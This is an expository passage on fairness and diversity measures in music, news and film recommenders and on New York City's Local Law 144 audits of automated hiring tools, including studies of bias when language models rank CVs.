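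Checking whether the software finds the true frontier is difficult because even one user and 100 jokes give about 17 trillion possible sets of ten. The researchers therefore drew 100 small samples from each dataset, with two to five users and at most five items, and tried every possibility. The software's frontier matched the true one exactly in at least 93% of samples from every dataset. This is reassuring, but it does not show that the match is as close for thousands of users.

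The researchers then compared the distance method with averaging and found that the two disagreed about the best recommender in 29% of comparisons. In a second test, they started with perfectly relevant lists and, at each step, replaced the lists of another tenth of users with random irrelevant items, which reasonably imitates increasing noise. The methods disagreed in 74% of these comparisons. Existing measures that combine fairness with relevance also did not reliably reproduce the distance method's rankings.

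When the methods disagree, there is no independent correct answer to show which is right. The researchers therefore also checked how closely each method followed simple counts of relevant items and of different items recommended, and treated a strong link as a sign of imbalance. By this test, averaging was more lopsided on four datasets and the distance method on the other two. The distance method's results also depend on how distance is calculated, and if the evaluator adds up the two shortfalls instead of squaring them, the method ranks recommenders exactly as averaging does.

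Another problem is that the frontier is computed from the correct answers, so real recommenders are usually far from it. If the reference point is 0.9 for both goals and fairness is 1 minus the Gini index, the most accurate Last.fm recommender, with 0.261 for accuracy and 0.128 for fairness, is 1.00 away from that point. A useless recommender that gave every item equal exposure and never found a relevant one would be only 0.91 away, and so would score better. An evaluator who notices this can avoid it by choosing a reference point nearer the high-accuracy end of the frontier. Anyone who used this method on private recommenders would need to check that more noise did not improve the score.

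On the frontiers for the joke dataset and one video dataset, some lists were almost perfectly relevant and almost perfectly fair by most of the measures. The conflict between relevance and fairness on those datasets therefore comes mainly from errors in predicting what people like. Better predictions could reduce the conflict, but privacy noise would make it worse.

### What past data leave out

All of these experiments test recommendations against records of people's past choices. Rampisela notes that evaluators usually count an item without a rating as irrelevant. If a recommender suggests a little-known restaurant that a Yelp user would love but has never visited, the suggestion counts as a mistake. This happens less often to popular places because they have more reviews. Offline tests may therefore exaggerate how much accuracy a recommender loses by giving niche items more exposure.

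Past data also cannot show how people would react to a different list, whether they would trust the service more if it protected their privacy, or whether they would leave, so these questions require a live trial. *Beyond Centralization* (Slokom and Bellogin, 2026) reports a 53-day trial in which 22 people used a federated film recommender with an epsilon of 2. Participants could switch between ordinary personalised lists and lists in which 60% of the titles added genre variety.

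Participants clicked on 65.4% of the personalised recommendations and 62.1% of the more varied ones. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that users prefer personalisation and that variety works best as an option. The evidence for a preference is weak. The trial recorded 1,867 recommendations, and even if these were split evenly between the two kinds of list, the 3.3-point gap would be only about one and a half standard errors. Participants also chose when to switch. The results could also mean that people accept a good deal of variety and click only slightly less often.

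Participants changed their settings 248 times and gave an average satisfaction rating of 3.9 out of 5, so private recommendation was at least acceptable to this small group. Nobody used a version without noise, so it is unknown what users lost in exchange for privacy. The published results also do not include how evenly exposure was distributed across the 8,807 titles.

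## Music and news recommendation: exposure for creators and variety for audiences

Slokom and Bellogin varied their film lists by genre, but diversity in recommendation can also mean giving musicians a chance to reach listeners, or showing newspaper readers more than one side of an argument. A service can achieve one kind of diversity without achieving the others.

### Variety within a list and exposure across artists

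The usual measure of variety within a list is the average distance between its items. For a list of $n$ items, where $d(i,j)$ is the distance between items $i$ and $j$, it is

$$\text{average distance}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

Suppose the distance between two songs is the share of their combined tags that they do not have in common. The first song has the tags pop and dance, the second has pop and rock, and the third has only jazz. The first two share one of three tags, so the distance between them is 0.67. Neither shares a tag with the third, so the other two distances are each 1. The average distance is (0.67 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.89. If the third song's only tag were pop, the average would be 0.56.

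This measure ignores who made the songs. A playlist of Louis Armstrong, Metallica and Dolly Parton has the most genre variety possible for three songs, but every artist on it is already famous. Suppose a service has three jazz artists, three metal bands and three country singers, and recommends three of these nine artists to each of three listeners. The distance between two artists is 1 if their genres differ and 0 if not.

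| What each listener gets | Average distance | Artists who appear | Gini index of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The biggest star of each genre | 1 | 3 of 9 | 0.67 |
| All three artists of one genre, a different genre for each listener | 0 | 9 of 9 | 0 |
| One artist of each genre, with no artist repeated | 1 | 9 of 9 | 0 |

The approach in the last row achieves both goals, but only by ignoring taste, so it recommends metal even to listeners who hate it. Recommenders that follow taste alone spread exposure unevenly. *Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) simulated lists of 20 artists for 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm, and the less exposed half of the artists got 11% of the exposure.

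### Spotify's trade-off between relevance and exposure

Mehrotra, McInerney and colleagues (2018), in *Towards a Fair Marketplace*, studied how much Spotify could do for less popular artists before listeners minded. They scored sets of songs for relevance to the listener and for fairness to artists. A set counted as fairer if its artists covered a wider range of popularity. One of their policies picked the set with the highest value of

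$$(1-\beta)\times\text{relevance}+\beta\times\text{fairness},$$

where $\beta$ is the weight on fairness. If one set scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.3 for fairness, and another scores 0.8 and 0.6, the policy switches from the first to the second when $\beta$ passes 0.25.

They estimated listeners' satisfaction from past logs, without a live test. The usual method is to reweight the responses recorded under the old system. If the old system showed a playlist in 10% of cases and the new policy would show it in 20%, each recorded response to that playlist counts twice.

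According to Zehlike and colleagues, choosing sets for fairness alone lowered satisfaction by 35% compared with choosing them for relevance alone. However, satisfaction did not fall significantly when fairness had a weight of 20% or less. Very few sets were both highly relevant and very fair. Policies that adapted to each listener's taste for less popular artists did better than policies that treated everyone alike, but they require the service to learn that taste.

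In a later study, *Putting Popularity Bias Mitigation to the Test* (2024), Ungruh, Dinnissen and colleagues asked 40 people to judge personalised lists of songs. Lists that promoted less popular songs were less familiar to listeners, but satisfaction did not fall, and the sense of discovery from unfamiliar songs could raise it. A sample this small could miss a drop in satisfaction, though the result is consistent with Spotify's.

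### Women artists and local music

Research on women artists asks whether a recommender amplifies an imbalance that already exists in what people play. *Exploring Artist Gender Bias in Music Recommendation* (2020) measures this as bias disparity, the relative change between a group's share of listening and its share of recommendations:

$$\text{bias disparity}=\frac{\text{share of recommendations}-\text{share of listening}}{\text{share of listening}}.$$

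If women perform 25% of the songs in people's histories and 20% of the songs the service recommends, the disparity is −20%. A disparity of zero would mean only that the service reproduces the existing imbalance. The measure also requires knowing each artist's gender, which the researchers found hard to determine.

A small disparity can compound, because the service trains its next model on what people play. If listeners played only what the service recommended, and each retraining cut women's share by another fifth, it would fall from 25% to 20%, then 16%, then 12.8%. Real listeners also find music elsewhere, so the decline would be slower. Ferraro, Ekstrand and Bauer (2024) simulated this loop in *It's Not You, It's Me* and found that re-ranking affected gender fairness over time more than the way the simulated listeners chose music.

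Lesota, Geiger and Walder (2024) ran a similar simulation for nationality in *Oh, Behave!*. Most of the recommenders they tested reduced the share of local artists over time, and listeners in less represented countries, such as Finland, lost the most local music. Some recommenders kept the average shares of local and American music steady without matching the tastes of each country, so a steady average does not show that Finnish musicians are doing well.

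### Live tests at YouTube Music

Simulations depend on guesses about how people respond. In *Breaking the Loop*, Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues (2026) tested six changes on the YouTube Music home page over two weeks, with millions of daily visitors seeing each version. The researchers wanted people to hear more new releases (music less than about a week old) and more music they had never played. The ranking model learns continuously from the past four weeks of activity, so the songs it ranks high today supply much of its future training data.

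The simplest change multiplied the scores of recent releases after the model had scored them. Continuously retraining the model cancelled out the benefit of changes made at this stage. Another such change spread each list across older and newer releases, but it also weakened an existing rule that spread the list across artists, so some variety of artists was lost.

A second approach added a separate part to the model that learned, during training, how much a song's position and the user's device affected clicks. The service removed this part when ranking songs. Popular music became less dominant and the mix of artists more diverse, but people did not discover more new music. Correcting the bias in old records does not provide data on new songs, which have no record of plays.

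The approach that most helped new releases was to rank songs higher when the model's predictions for them were uncertain. Suppose the model predicts that a listener will click on a familiar song 10% of the time and a new one 8% of the time, but the prediction for the new song is much less certain. If uncertainty raises the familiar song's score by 2% and the new song's by 40%, their scores become 10.2 and 11.2, and the new song ranks first. The service then learns from the listener's response. With this approach, the home page lost some engagement or some diversity, depending on how the researchers used the uncertainty.

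Spotify's study relied on past logs, so it could not have detected the effect of retraining a model under a new policy. In the YouTube tests, more exposure for new releases or unfamiliar songs does not necessarily mean more exposure for small artists, because a new release can come from a star and a song that one listener has never played may be popular with others.

### Viewpoints in search results

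The variety of topics in a set of articles is a poor measure of the variety of opinions. Articles about taxes, football and the weather cover very different topics but may not disagree about anything, while three articles for, against and undecided about one tax plan share a topic but express different opinions.

In *Assessing Viewpoint Diversity in Search Results Using Ranking Fairness Metrics*, Draws, Tintarev and Gadiraju (2020) apply fairness metrics to viewpoints, as other researchers apply them to groups of people. For the query "Should zoos exist?", they rate each result on a seven-point scale from −3 (close every zoo) to +3 (open more). They can then test whether opposing zoos affects a page's rank, as an auditor might test whether sex affects a job applicant's rank. One of their metrics is almost the same as the NDKL that LinkedIn used.

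A ranking passes if each viewpoint's share of the top results matches its share of all the results. This test detects when a search engine pushes one side down, but not when the full set of results is already imbalanced. LinkedIn similarly used the candidates who matched a search as its baseline.

### RADio: variety according to a theory of democracy

A newsroom that wants to change the existing mix has to specify what it wants instead. *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025) distinguishes descriptive diversity, variety that a formula can measure in any kind of list, from normative diversity, which serves democratic or ethical goals. *Recommenders with a mission* (2020) proposed five measures of normative diversity, and *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) put them on a common scale.

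Vrijenhoek and colleagues start from four theories of democracy. In the liberal theory, readers know what is best for them, so a recommender should follow their interests. In the participatory theory, citizens need shared knowledge of important events. In the deliberative theory, debate should be calm and give each side equal space. In the critical theory, journalism should challenge the existing order and amplify rarely heard voices. They consider none of these theories better than the others and leave the choice to the news organisation.

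Each measure compares a recommended list with something else. A high score means a large difference.

| Measure | Compares the list with | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration, by topic | The reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration, by difficulty of the text | The reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
| Fragmentation (do readers get different stories?) | Other readers' lists | High | Low | Low | – |
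| Activation (how emotional is the tone?) | All available articles | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation (which viewpoints appear?) | All available articles | – | Same shares | Equal shares | Reversed shares |
| Alternative voices (do minorities get a say?) | All available articles | – | Medium | – | High |

If $P(x)$ is the share of category $x$ in the comparison set, $Q(x)$ its share in the list and $M(x)$ the average of the two, the difference is

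$$D=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)}+\tfrac12\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}}.$$

The score runs from 0 when the shares are identical to 1 when the sets have nothing in common. Articles higher in the list count more, with a weight of 1 for the first, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. If a list has two articles about the government followed by two about the opposition, the government's share is 72%.

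Suppose 80% of the available articles are about the government and 20% about the opposition. Four possible lists would have these representation scores.

| Government's share of the list | What the reader gets | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | The same mix as the available articles | 0 |
| 50% | Equal shares | 0.27 |
| 20% | Reversed shares | 0.53 |
| 98% | Almost no opposition | 0.26 |

A deliberative newsroom would want the second list and strongly object to the fourth, but the two score nearly the same because the measure shows how far a list is from the available mix, not in which direction. *Democratizing News Recommenders* (2025) warns that these scores are not good or bad in themselves. An editor also needs to see the shares. *D-RDW* (2025) works with the shares directly, selecting recommendations using target distributions, for instance of the parties that articles mention.

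The categories are a bigger weakness. Vrijenhoek and colleagues tried the measures on articles from Microsoft's news service, using software to identify viewpoints and minority voices. The software approximated viewpoints by the politicians and parties an article mentioned, so an attack on a party could count the same as praise for it. It treated a named person as a minority voice if it could not link them to a Wikipedia page. A wealthy person without a page might therefore qualify, while a senator from an ethnic minority would not. The researchers meant to show how the measures work, and a newsroom that adopted them would need better labels.

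### Do varied lists change what people read or think?

Even light personalisation can spread readers' attention across more stories, because a single front page sends everyone to the same few. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* (2025) reports that when the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten tested a small amount of personalisation, readers found relevant articles faster and spent more time reading. Their reading also became more diverse and less concentrated on already popular stories, among both occasional and very active readers.

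Readers can still choose narrowly from a varied list. Park (2026), in *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, compared what a mobile news app recommended between January and June 2026 with what people opened. Someone who opens five articles cannot cover ten categories, so Park compared clicks with equally small samples of the recommendations. This reduced the gap in variety but did not remove it. Among the 251 users with enough data, clicks were more concentrated than recommendations by 0.082 on an index that sums the squares of each category's share. Going from reading five categories equally to reading the equivalent of about three and a half, for example, would raise the index by about that much.

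Neither study measured opinions. Draws and colleagues cite experiments in which rearranging search results to favour one side changed people's views. Those experiments are a good reason to worry about slanted rankings, but they don't show that balanced ones make people better informed or more tolerant.

### What exposure leaves out

Measures of fairness to artists mostly count exposure. Patro, Porcaro and colleagues (2022) object in *Fair ranking* that such measures usually assume that the relevance of each item and the attention each position brings are known, and that what happens afterwards can be ignored. Later work supports much of this objection and answers part of it.

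YouTube Music's uncertainty boost is a partial answer because it uses the uncertainty of the model's predictions to choose which items to try next. But predictions can be wrong even when their estimated uncertainty is low. If the model has plenty of past data on women artists and those data lead it to underrate them, its estimated uncertainty will be low and these artists will get no boost.

Patro and colleagues note that attention depends on page layout, pictures and timing as well as position. In Park's data, where a list was available for comparison, only 11.29% of clicks went to articles recommended that day, against 9.13% expected by chance. Many readers arrived through headlines, category pages or other parts of the app, and the logs cannot show whether someone saw the list before clicking. A fairness rule for that list would therefore have covered only a small part of what publishers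 gained from the app.

**Effects over time.** Early exposure can determine how visible an item is later. In the simulation in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026), ranking by popularity almost completely determined an item's visibility within the first third of its lifetime. By the tenth time step, the correlation between early reactions and later visibility was 0.98. When the system instead recommended what similar users liked, the correlation stayed near zero. Giving an artist a fair share of exposure only after the first few weeks may therefore be too late.

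Small changes can also have large effects. In the field experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a video platform altered at most one in 400 recommendations for some users for a week. Their total use rose by about 2% that week and their night-time use by nearly 15%, and engagement remained higher for several weeks. The researchers attribute this to the recommender adapting to the change.

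Creators respond to how much exposure they get. In an example from *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), a mainstream creator gets 200 of every 210 exposures, a niche creator gets 10, and a third, whose work nobody prefers, gets none. The last two are likely to leave. Guaranteeing every creator a minimum of exposure keeps the niche creator, whom a small group of users values highly, but it also forces the service to promote the third creator. Creators can also exploit such a guarantee. If ten songs get equal exposure and one artist uploads a near-copy, that artist's share rises from 10% to 18%.

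Patro and colleagues add that exposure may not benefit the person who gets it. For example, a service could give a new band plenty of exposure by playing it only to existing fans. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) suggests measuring how often a service recommends an artist to receptive listeners who don't yet know the music. Such benefits take time to appear. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) studied a Japanese-style "spot work" platform, where people take short jobs. A new algorithm shifted recommendations towards active employers within a month, but simulations suggested that the effect on filled jobs would build gradually. Likewise, a short test on a music service could show that artists were getting more exposure but end before anyone could tell whether they had gained an audience.

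### Profiles, privacy and what people want to know

A recommender needs data about a person to offer variety that suits them. Spotify's adaptive policies used each listener's tolerance for less popular artists, and a news service needs a record of what someone reads to offer something different. That record can also reveal the person's political views.

How much personal data a newsroom needs depends partly on its theory of democracy. The liberal and participatory theories both call for calibration, which uses each reader's history. The deliberative theory requires only readers' recommendation lists and the available articles, so a service could meet its goals without profiling anybody by giving everyone the same list. The critical theory does not require comparing readers, but it does require labels for the people journalists quote, who may not want software to guess whether they belong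 to a minority.

Asking readers for their interests is less intrusive than recording everything they open. Users of Park's news app chose categories when they joined and could change them later. Their choices matched their reading better than chance but left out some of the categories they read most. A service that relied on stated interests would therefore predict clicks less accurately, although its recommendations might be closer to what people want to read than to what they open out of habit.

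Listeners seem to welcome some control over their recommendations. In *User-Driven Fairness in Music Recommendations*, Dutch listeners used controls for artists' popularity, gender and nationality and for variety of genre. In 42 sessions, the controls made recommendations seem fairer and more worthwhile. Listeners cared most about genre and least about nationality, so a service that left fairness entirely to such controls would probably do little for Finnish musicians.

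A service can also show people what it has inferred about their preferences. *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* (2026) gave some readers an editable description of those inferences. Of 146 participants, 44 failed a check for careless clicking and were excluded from the analysis. Readers that inattentive might never open a profile page in an ordinary app, so the default settings would still matter a lot.

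*Improving Fairness and Transparency for Artists in Music Recommender Systems* reports that artists, too, would like services to be more open with both artists and listeners. Dinnissen and Bauer found that artists and listeners share some goals, although researchers often assume that fairness to artists must disadvantage listeners. But Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) object in *Recommending With, Not For* that designers still usually decide which goals count. These researchers want listeners, artists and others to help design and evaluate recommenders from the start. A listener with a gender control can ask for more music by women, but the company has already chosen which controls to offer and how they are set by default.

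## Hiring tools in New York: fairness through published audits

Spotify and YouTube Music chose which kind of fairness to measure. In 2021, New York City passed a law that made this choice for employers that screen job applicants with software. The law required them to publish a statistic called the impact ratio every year. An earlier attempt to deal with the city's own algorithms had produced nothing as specific.

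### A task force that struggled to define its subject

Local Law 49 of 2018 set up a task force to examine the automated decision systems that New York City agencies used. According to Julia Stoyanovich, who was a member, the task force had to propose ways for people to request an explanation of a decision, for the city to check systems for discrimination and deal with any harm, and for agencies to archive systems with their data. The law covered only agencies, but *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019) predicted that it would also affect the companies that sell them software.

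The task force began work in May 2018 and reported in November 2019. Its report committed the city to using automated decision systems where they help, reducing the harm they do, and promoting fairness and transparency. Agencies could not be tested against these aims. The members also spent months trying to agree on what counted as an automated decision system. In the examples Stoyanovich and colleagues give, software that screens CVs clearly counts and a calculator clearly doesn't, but whether a spreadsheet formula counts depends on what people use it for.

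Progress since then has been slow. In August 2026, City & State (2026) reported that the state comptroller, who audits public bodies, had found that the city still relied on agencies to report their own AI tools and that some risk assessments were voluntary. The New York City Council (2025) had voted in November 2025 to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability and require standards for the city's use of AI.

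### Which hiring tools the law covers

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* avoids the spreadsheet problem by covering only a narrow set of tools. The law and the rules that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection adopted in 2023 apply to tools that predict how well a candidate will do or sort candidates into groups, but only if a computer chose at least some of the inputs or their weights to make the predictions more accurate. A manager who writes a formula giving equal weight to experience and college grades therefore needs no audit, even if the resulting ranking is biased. For the same reason, the law does not cover most score-based rankings of the kind that Ranking Facts labels.

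The tool must also "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the rules, it does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, the law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 40% and two interviews 30% each, but not if the score gets 30% and the interviews 35% each. Applicants can't see these weights, and many employers probably never write them down.

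The law protects only people who have applied for a specific job or are up for promotion. The city's guidance exempts software that searches a bank of CVs or invites people to apply. The law therefore mostly does not cover LinkedIn's recruiter search or Meta's job advertisements, although both affect who applies.

An employer that uses a covered tool for a job based in the city has three duties. An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days before using the tool, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. One general notice on the employer's careers page is enough. Applicants may ask for another selection process, but the employer does not have to provide one. The law does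 not entitle applicants to their score or their place in the ranking.

The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts separately. Using a tool for thirty days without an audit could therefore cost up to $44,000. The law requires no action on the audit's results, so an employer whose audit reveals a large gap between groups pays no fine under this law and can keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

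### The impact ratio

When a tool simply selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group rate. In the city's worked example, the tool selected 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%), so the women's ratio is 0.98.

Where a tool gives scores, the auditor counts the people who scored above the median of the whole sample:

$$\text{scoring rate}=\frac{\text{members of the group above the median}}{\text{all members of the group}},\qquad \text{impact ratio}=\frac{\text{scoring rate of the group}}{\text{highest scoring rate of any group}}.$$

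Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply, and 110 men and 40 women score above the median. The men's rate is 0.55 and the women's is 0.40, so the women's impact ratio is 0.40/0.55, or 0.73. Federal agencies generally take a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no threshold.

This ratio does not measure how women fare at the top of the ranking, because it would be the same wherever the 40 women ranked among the 150 people above the median.

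| Places of the 40 women above the median | Impact ratio | Women in the first ten places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | 0.73 | 10 |
| Spread evenly from 1 to 150 | 0.73 | 2 or 3 |
| 111 to 150 | 0.73 | 0 |

Even a perfect ratio guarantees little. If 100 men and 50 women are ranked, with 50 of the men in the first 50 places and 25 of the women in the next 25, half of each group is above the median and the ratio is 1. But an employer that interviews the top ten, or even the top 50, will not meet a single woman. The measures from earlier sections, such as skew at a given cut-off or the minimums in *FA\*IR*, would reveal this, as would a selection rate calculated at the employer's actual cut-off.

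The city was right to require auditors to calculate ratios for combinations of sex and race as well as for each separately, since many researchers' measures omit these combinations. In the city's example of a tool that scores "culture fit", the ratio is 0.82 for women as a whole and 0.65 for Asian people, but 0.33 for Asian women, because only 3 of the 12 scored above the median.

But numbers this small are unreliable. In the example with 1,390 men, the tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, which gives a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let an auditor leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and these 17 women are well below that. Excluding them avoids a noisy figure, but then nobody calculates whether the tool treats them badly.

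### People who don't give their sex or race

Many applicants leave these questions blank. LinkedIn fills such gaps by estimating race from surnames and postcodes. In New York, the department's guidance bars auditors from using inferred data. They exclude applicants with missing answers from the calculation and report how many there were.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, worked out how much this can matter. If a tool selected $s$ of the $n$ people known to belong to a group, and $x$ applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

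$$\frac{s}{n+x}\;\le\;\text{selection rate}\;\le\;\frac{s+x}{n+x}.$$

Suppose a tool selected 110 of 200 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants did not state their sex. Leaving out those 50, the published ratio of the women's selection rate to the men's would be 0.73. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would be 27% and the ratio 0.48. If all 50 were women whom it selected, the women's rate would be 60% and the ratio 1.09. The published ratio is therefore compatible with both severe bias against women and a slight preference for them.

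Gerchick and colleagues collected 116 audits published between July 2023 and November 2024. In 83% of them, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several, applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Where the audit gave enough detail to calculate a range, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they had the same mix of groups as the other applicants, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

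The ban on inference seems defensible for a published legal document, because software guesses race badly and an employer could choose the guessing method that gave the best ratio. But an audit that leaves out most applicants can be just as misleading. LinkedIn's approach of using probabilities only to estimate averages might have provided a useful second figure alongside the one based on self-reported data.

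### What the published audits contain

The data that the rules allow can also cause problems. An employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many companies, as long as the employer contributed some of its own data or has never used the tool before. The companies need not have been hiring for similar jobs. Suppose ten employers each have 100 male and 100 female applicants. Nine of them select 50 of each, and the tenth selects 50 men and 20 women. The tenth employer's own ratio is 0.40, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 470/500, or 0.94.

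Gerchick and colleagues found that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington had posted audits of interview tools from the vendor HireVue that appear to contain results from the same analyses. The audits may have pooled data from several employers. Readers usually could not tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

If there is too little real data, an auditor may use test data. The city requires only that the auditor explain where the test data came from, and sets no other standards for it. About 16% of the audit reports used test data. In one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will produce ratios close to 1 for any large group, regardless of how the tool treats real applicants.

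The ratio cannot exceed 1 if the auditor divides by the highest rate, but 54% of audits had at least one ratio above 1, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could count as having the highest rate. The law requires the date when the employer began using the tool, but this date was missing from 86% of audits.

The audits still contain some signs of unequal treatment. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios involved race, either alone or combined with sex. A full audit has 23 ratios (two for sex, seven for race and fourteen for combinations of the two), so some low values will arise by chance in small groups. Low ratios would be good reasons to investigate, but the law does not require anyone to do so.

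### How many employers comply?

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the documents that Local Law 144 requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, both under 5% of the total. They often had trouble finding these documents because employers put them in different parts of their sites.

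These figures do not show that the other 373 employers broke the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools don't "substantially assist" a decision. An outsider can't distinguish these employers from those that ignored the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". Of the 386 impact ratios in the reports they analysed, 96% were above 0.8. This may reflect which employers publish as much as how fair the tools are, since an employer with bad results has a reason to conclude that the law does not apply to it.

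The later search by Gerchick and colleagues took hundreds of hours and found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, over 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. Not all such software ranks people, so the gap between these figures overstates the problem, but this probably doesn't account for the whole gap. Only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023 were followed by another in 2024, although the law requires a new audit every year while the employer uses the tool.

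Groves and colleagues, who interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in 2024, heard that auditors struggled to get the data they needed. Some worried that the law's vague terms would let dishonest firms pick favourable data. Cen and Alur (2024) point out in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. The city does not approve or license auditors, and a tool's vendor can commission its audit. The rules bar auditors from having a financial interest in the employer or vendor, which excludes shareholders and staff but not a firm that hopes the same client will hire it again next year.

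### Two complaints in two years

The department relies mainly on complaints to find violations. According to Hoodline (2026), it received two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025, the period covered by the state comptroller's December 2025 audit.

One reason is that complaining was hard. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that when the comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 information line with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. A more basic reason is that applicants rarely know they have anything to complain about. The city asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, which applicants who never received a notice cannot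 know.

The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The comptroller reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and how companies posted the results. Both reviews covered only companies that had published something, so neither could have found an employer that used a tool but published nothing.

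The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it lacked the resources to do more than respond to complaints. The first claim is weak because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part, agreeing to train staff, track complaints and check whether companies renew their audits. It would not study why complaints were so rare, set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or commit to investigating all 17 potential violations.

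This may change under Samuel Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who became the department's commissioner in 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a bigger budget, more staff and a new research division, and advises companies to list the hiring tools they use. The firm names algorithmic decision-making, pricing, subscriptions and workers' rights among Levine's early priorities. In October Levine set out a plan to apply existing laws to AI, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

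### Arguments over the law

Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools altogether, even without enforcement. Whether that helps applicants depends on what replaced the software, since human recruiters discriminate too and nobody audits them under this law.

Vendors have used the audits in marketing. One wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even in audits that lacked demographic data for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit from that firm with a "fail". An impact ratio cannot justify a pass or a fail, because a low ratio may reflect real differences in qualifications, and there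 may be disparities in the top ten even when the ratio is high.

Civil rights groups and researchers object mainly to what the law leaves out. The audits cover sex and race but not age, disability or pregnancy. Groves and colleagues analysed public comments and concluded that industry lobbying had helped to narrow both the list of protected characteristics and the definition of a covered tool. Some auditors also criticise the law. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for complying with it, list problems with the law's data requirements, its impact ratios and the groups it includes.

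Gerchick and colleagues propose several fixes. Employers would send every audit to the city, which would keep them all on one public page in a machine-readable format. Each audit would identify the tool's version and the dates of the data. These changes would be cheap and would stop employers from overwriting the previous year's results, as several did. They would not produce audits from employers that claim to be exempt. To get those audits, the city would need employers to declare which tools they use and why the law does not cover them.

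The city has so far added studies and proposals. The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a report on how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. A bill from May 2026 would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement.

A change in state law may matter more. According to the law firm Ogletree, New York State's human rights law now requires an employer whose tool disadvantages a protected group to show that the tool is related to the job and necessary for the business, and that a less discriminatory method would not suffice. Unequal results therefore have a legal consequence that they lack under the city's law. A published ratio of 0.73 could become evidence against an employer, which gives employers a stronger reason not to publish one.

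### Language models that rank applications

The city wrote its rules with trained scoring models in mind. An employer can also paste a job description and CVs into a language model and ask it to rank the applicants, without any training on past hires. If that ranking counts for more than any other criterion, the law applies, but its requirements are poorly suited to this use.

There is no formula to disclose. An employer can meet the duty to give notice by listing the qualifications in its prompt, but the ranking may also depend on other things in the CV, such as a name, a postcode or a style of writing. Ranking Facts handled a similar gap between Recipe and Ingredients by measuring which attributes went with a high rank. With free text, even listing the attributes is hard. The order can also change when someone rewords the prompt or lists the CVs differently, so an audit from January may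 no longer describe the tool's rankings in June. The rules require an audit every year, but they don't require an earlier one when the tool changes.

Experiments that change only the name on a CV can test for bias more directly than the city's audits do. *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (Rozado, 2025) gave 22 models pairs of CVs for 70 occupations, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, then swapped the names. The models chose the woman's name 56.9% of the time. They chose whichever candidate came first in the prompt 63.5% of the time, so order affected their choices more than sex did. An employer could have a model compare each pair in both orders and ignore answers that change, but for 300 applicants that would take 89,700 comparisons.

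In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented CVs with randomly assigned names and qualifications. Women scored higher than equally qualified men, and Black men scored lower. The differences would change someone's chance of being hired by roughly 1 to 3 percentage points. A bias of this size would barely show in a New York audit, because if 50% of one group and 48% of another score above the median, the impact ratio is 0.96. It could still affect thousands of people if many employers used the same model.

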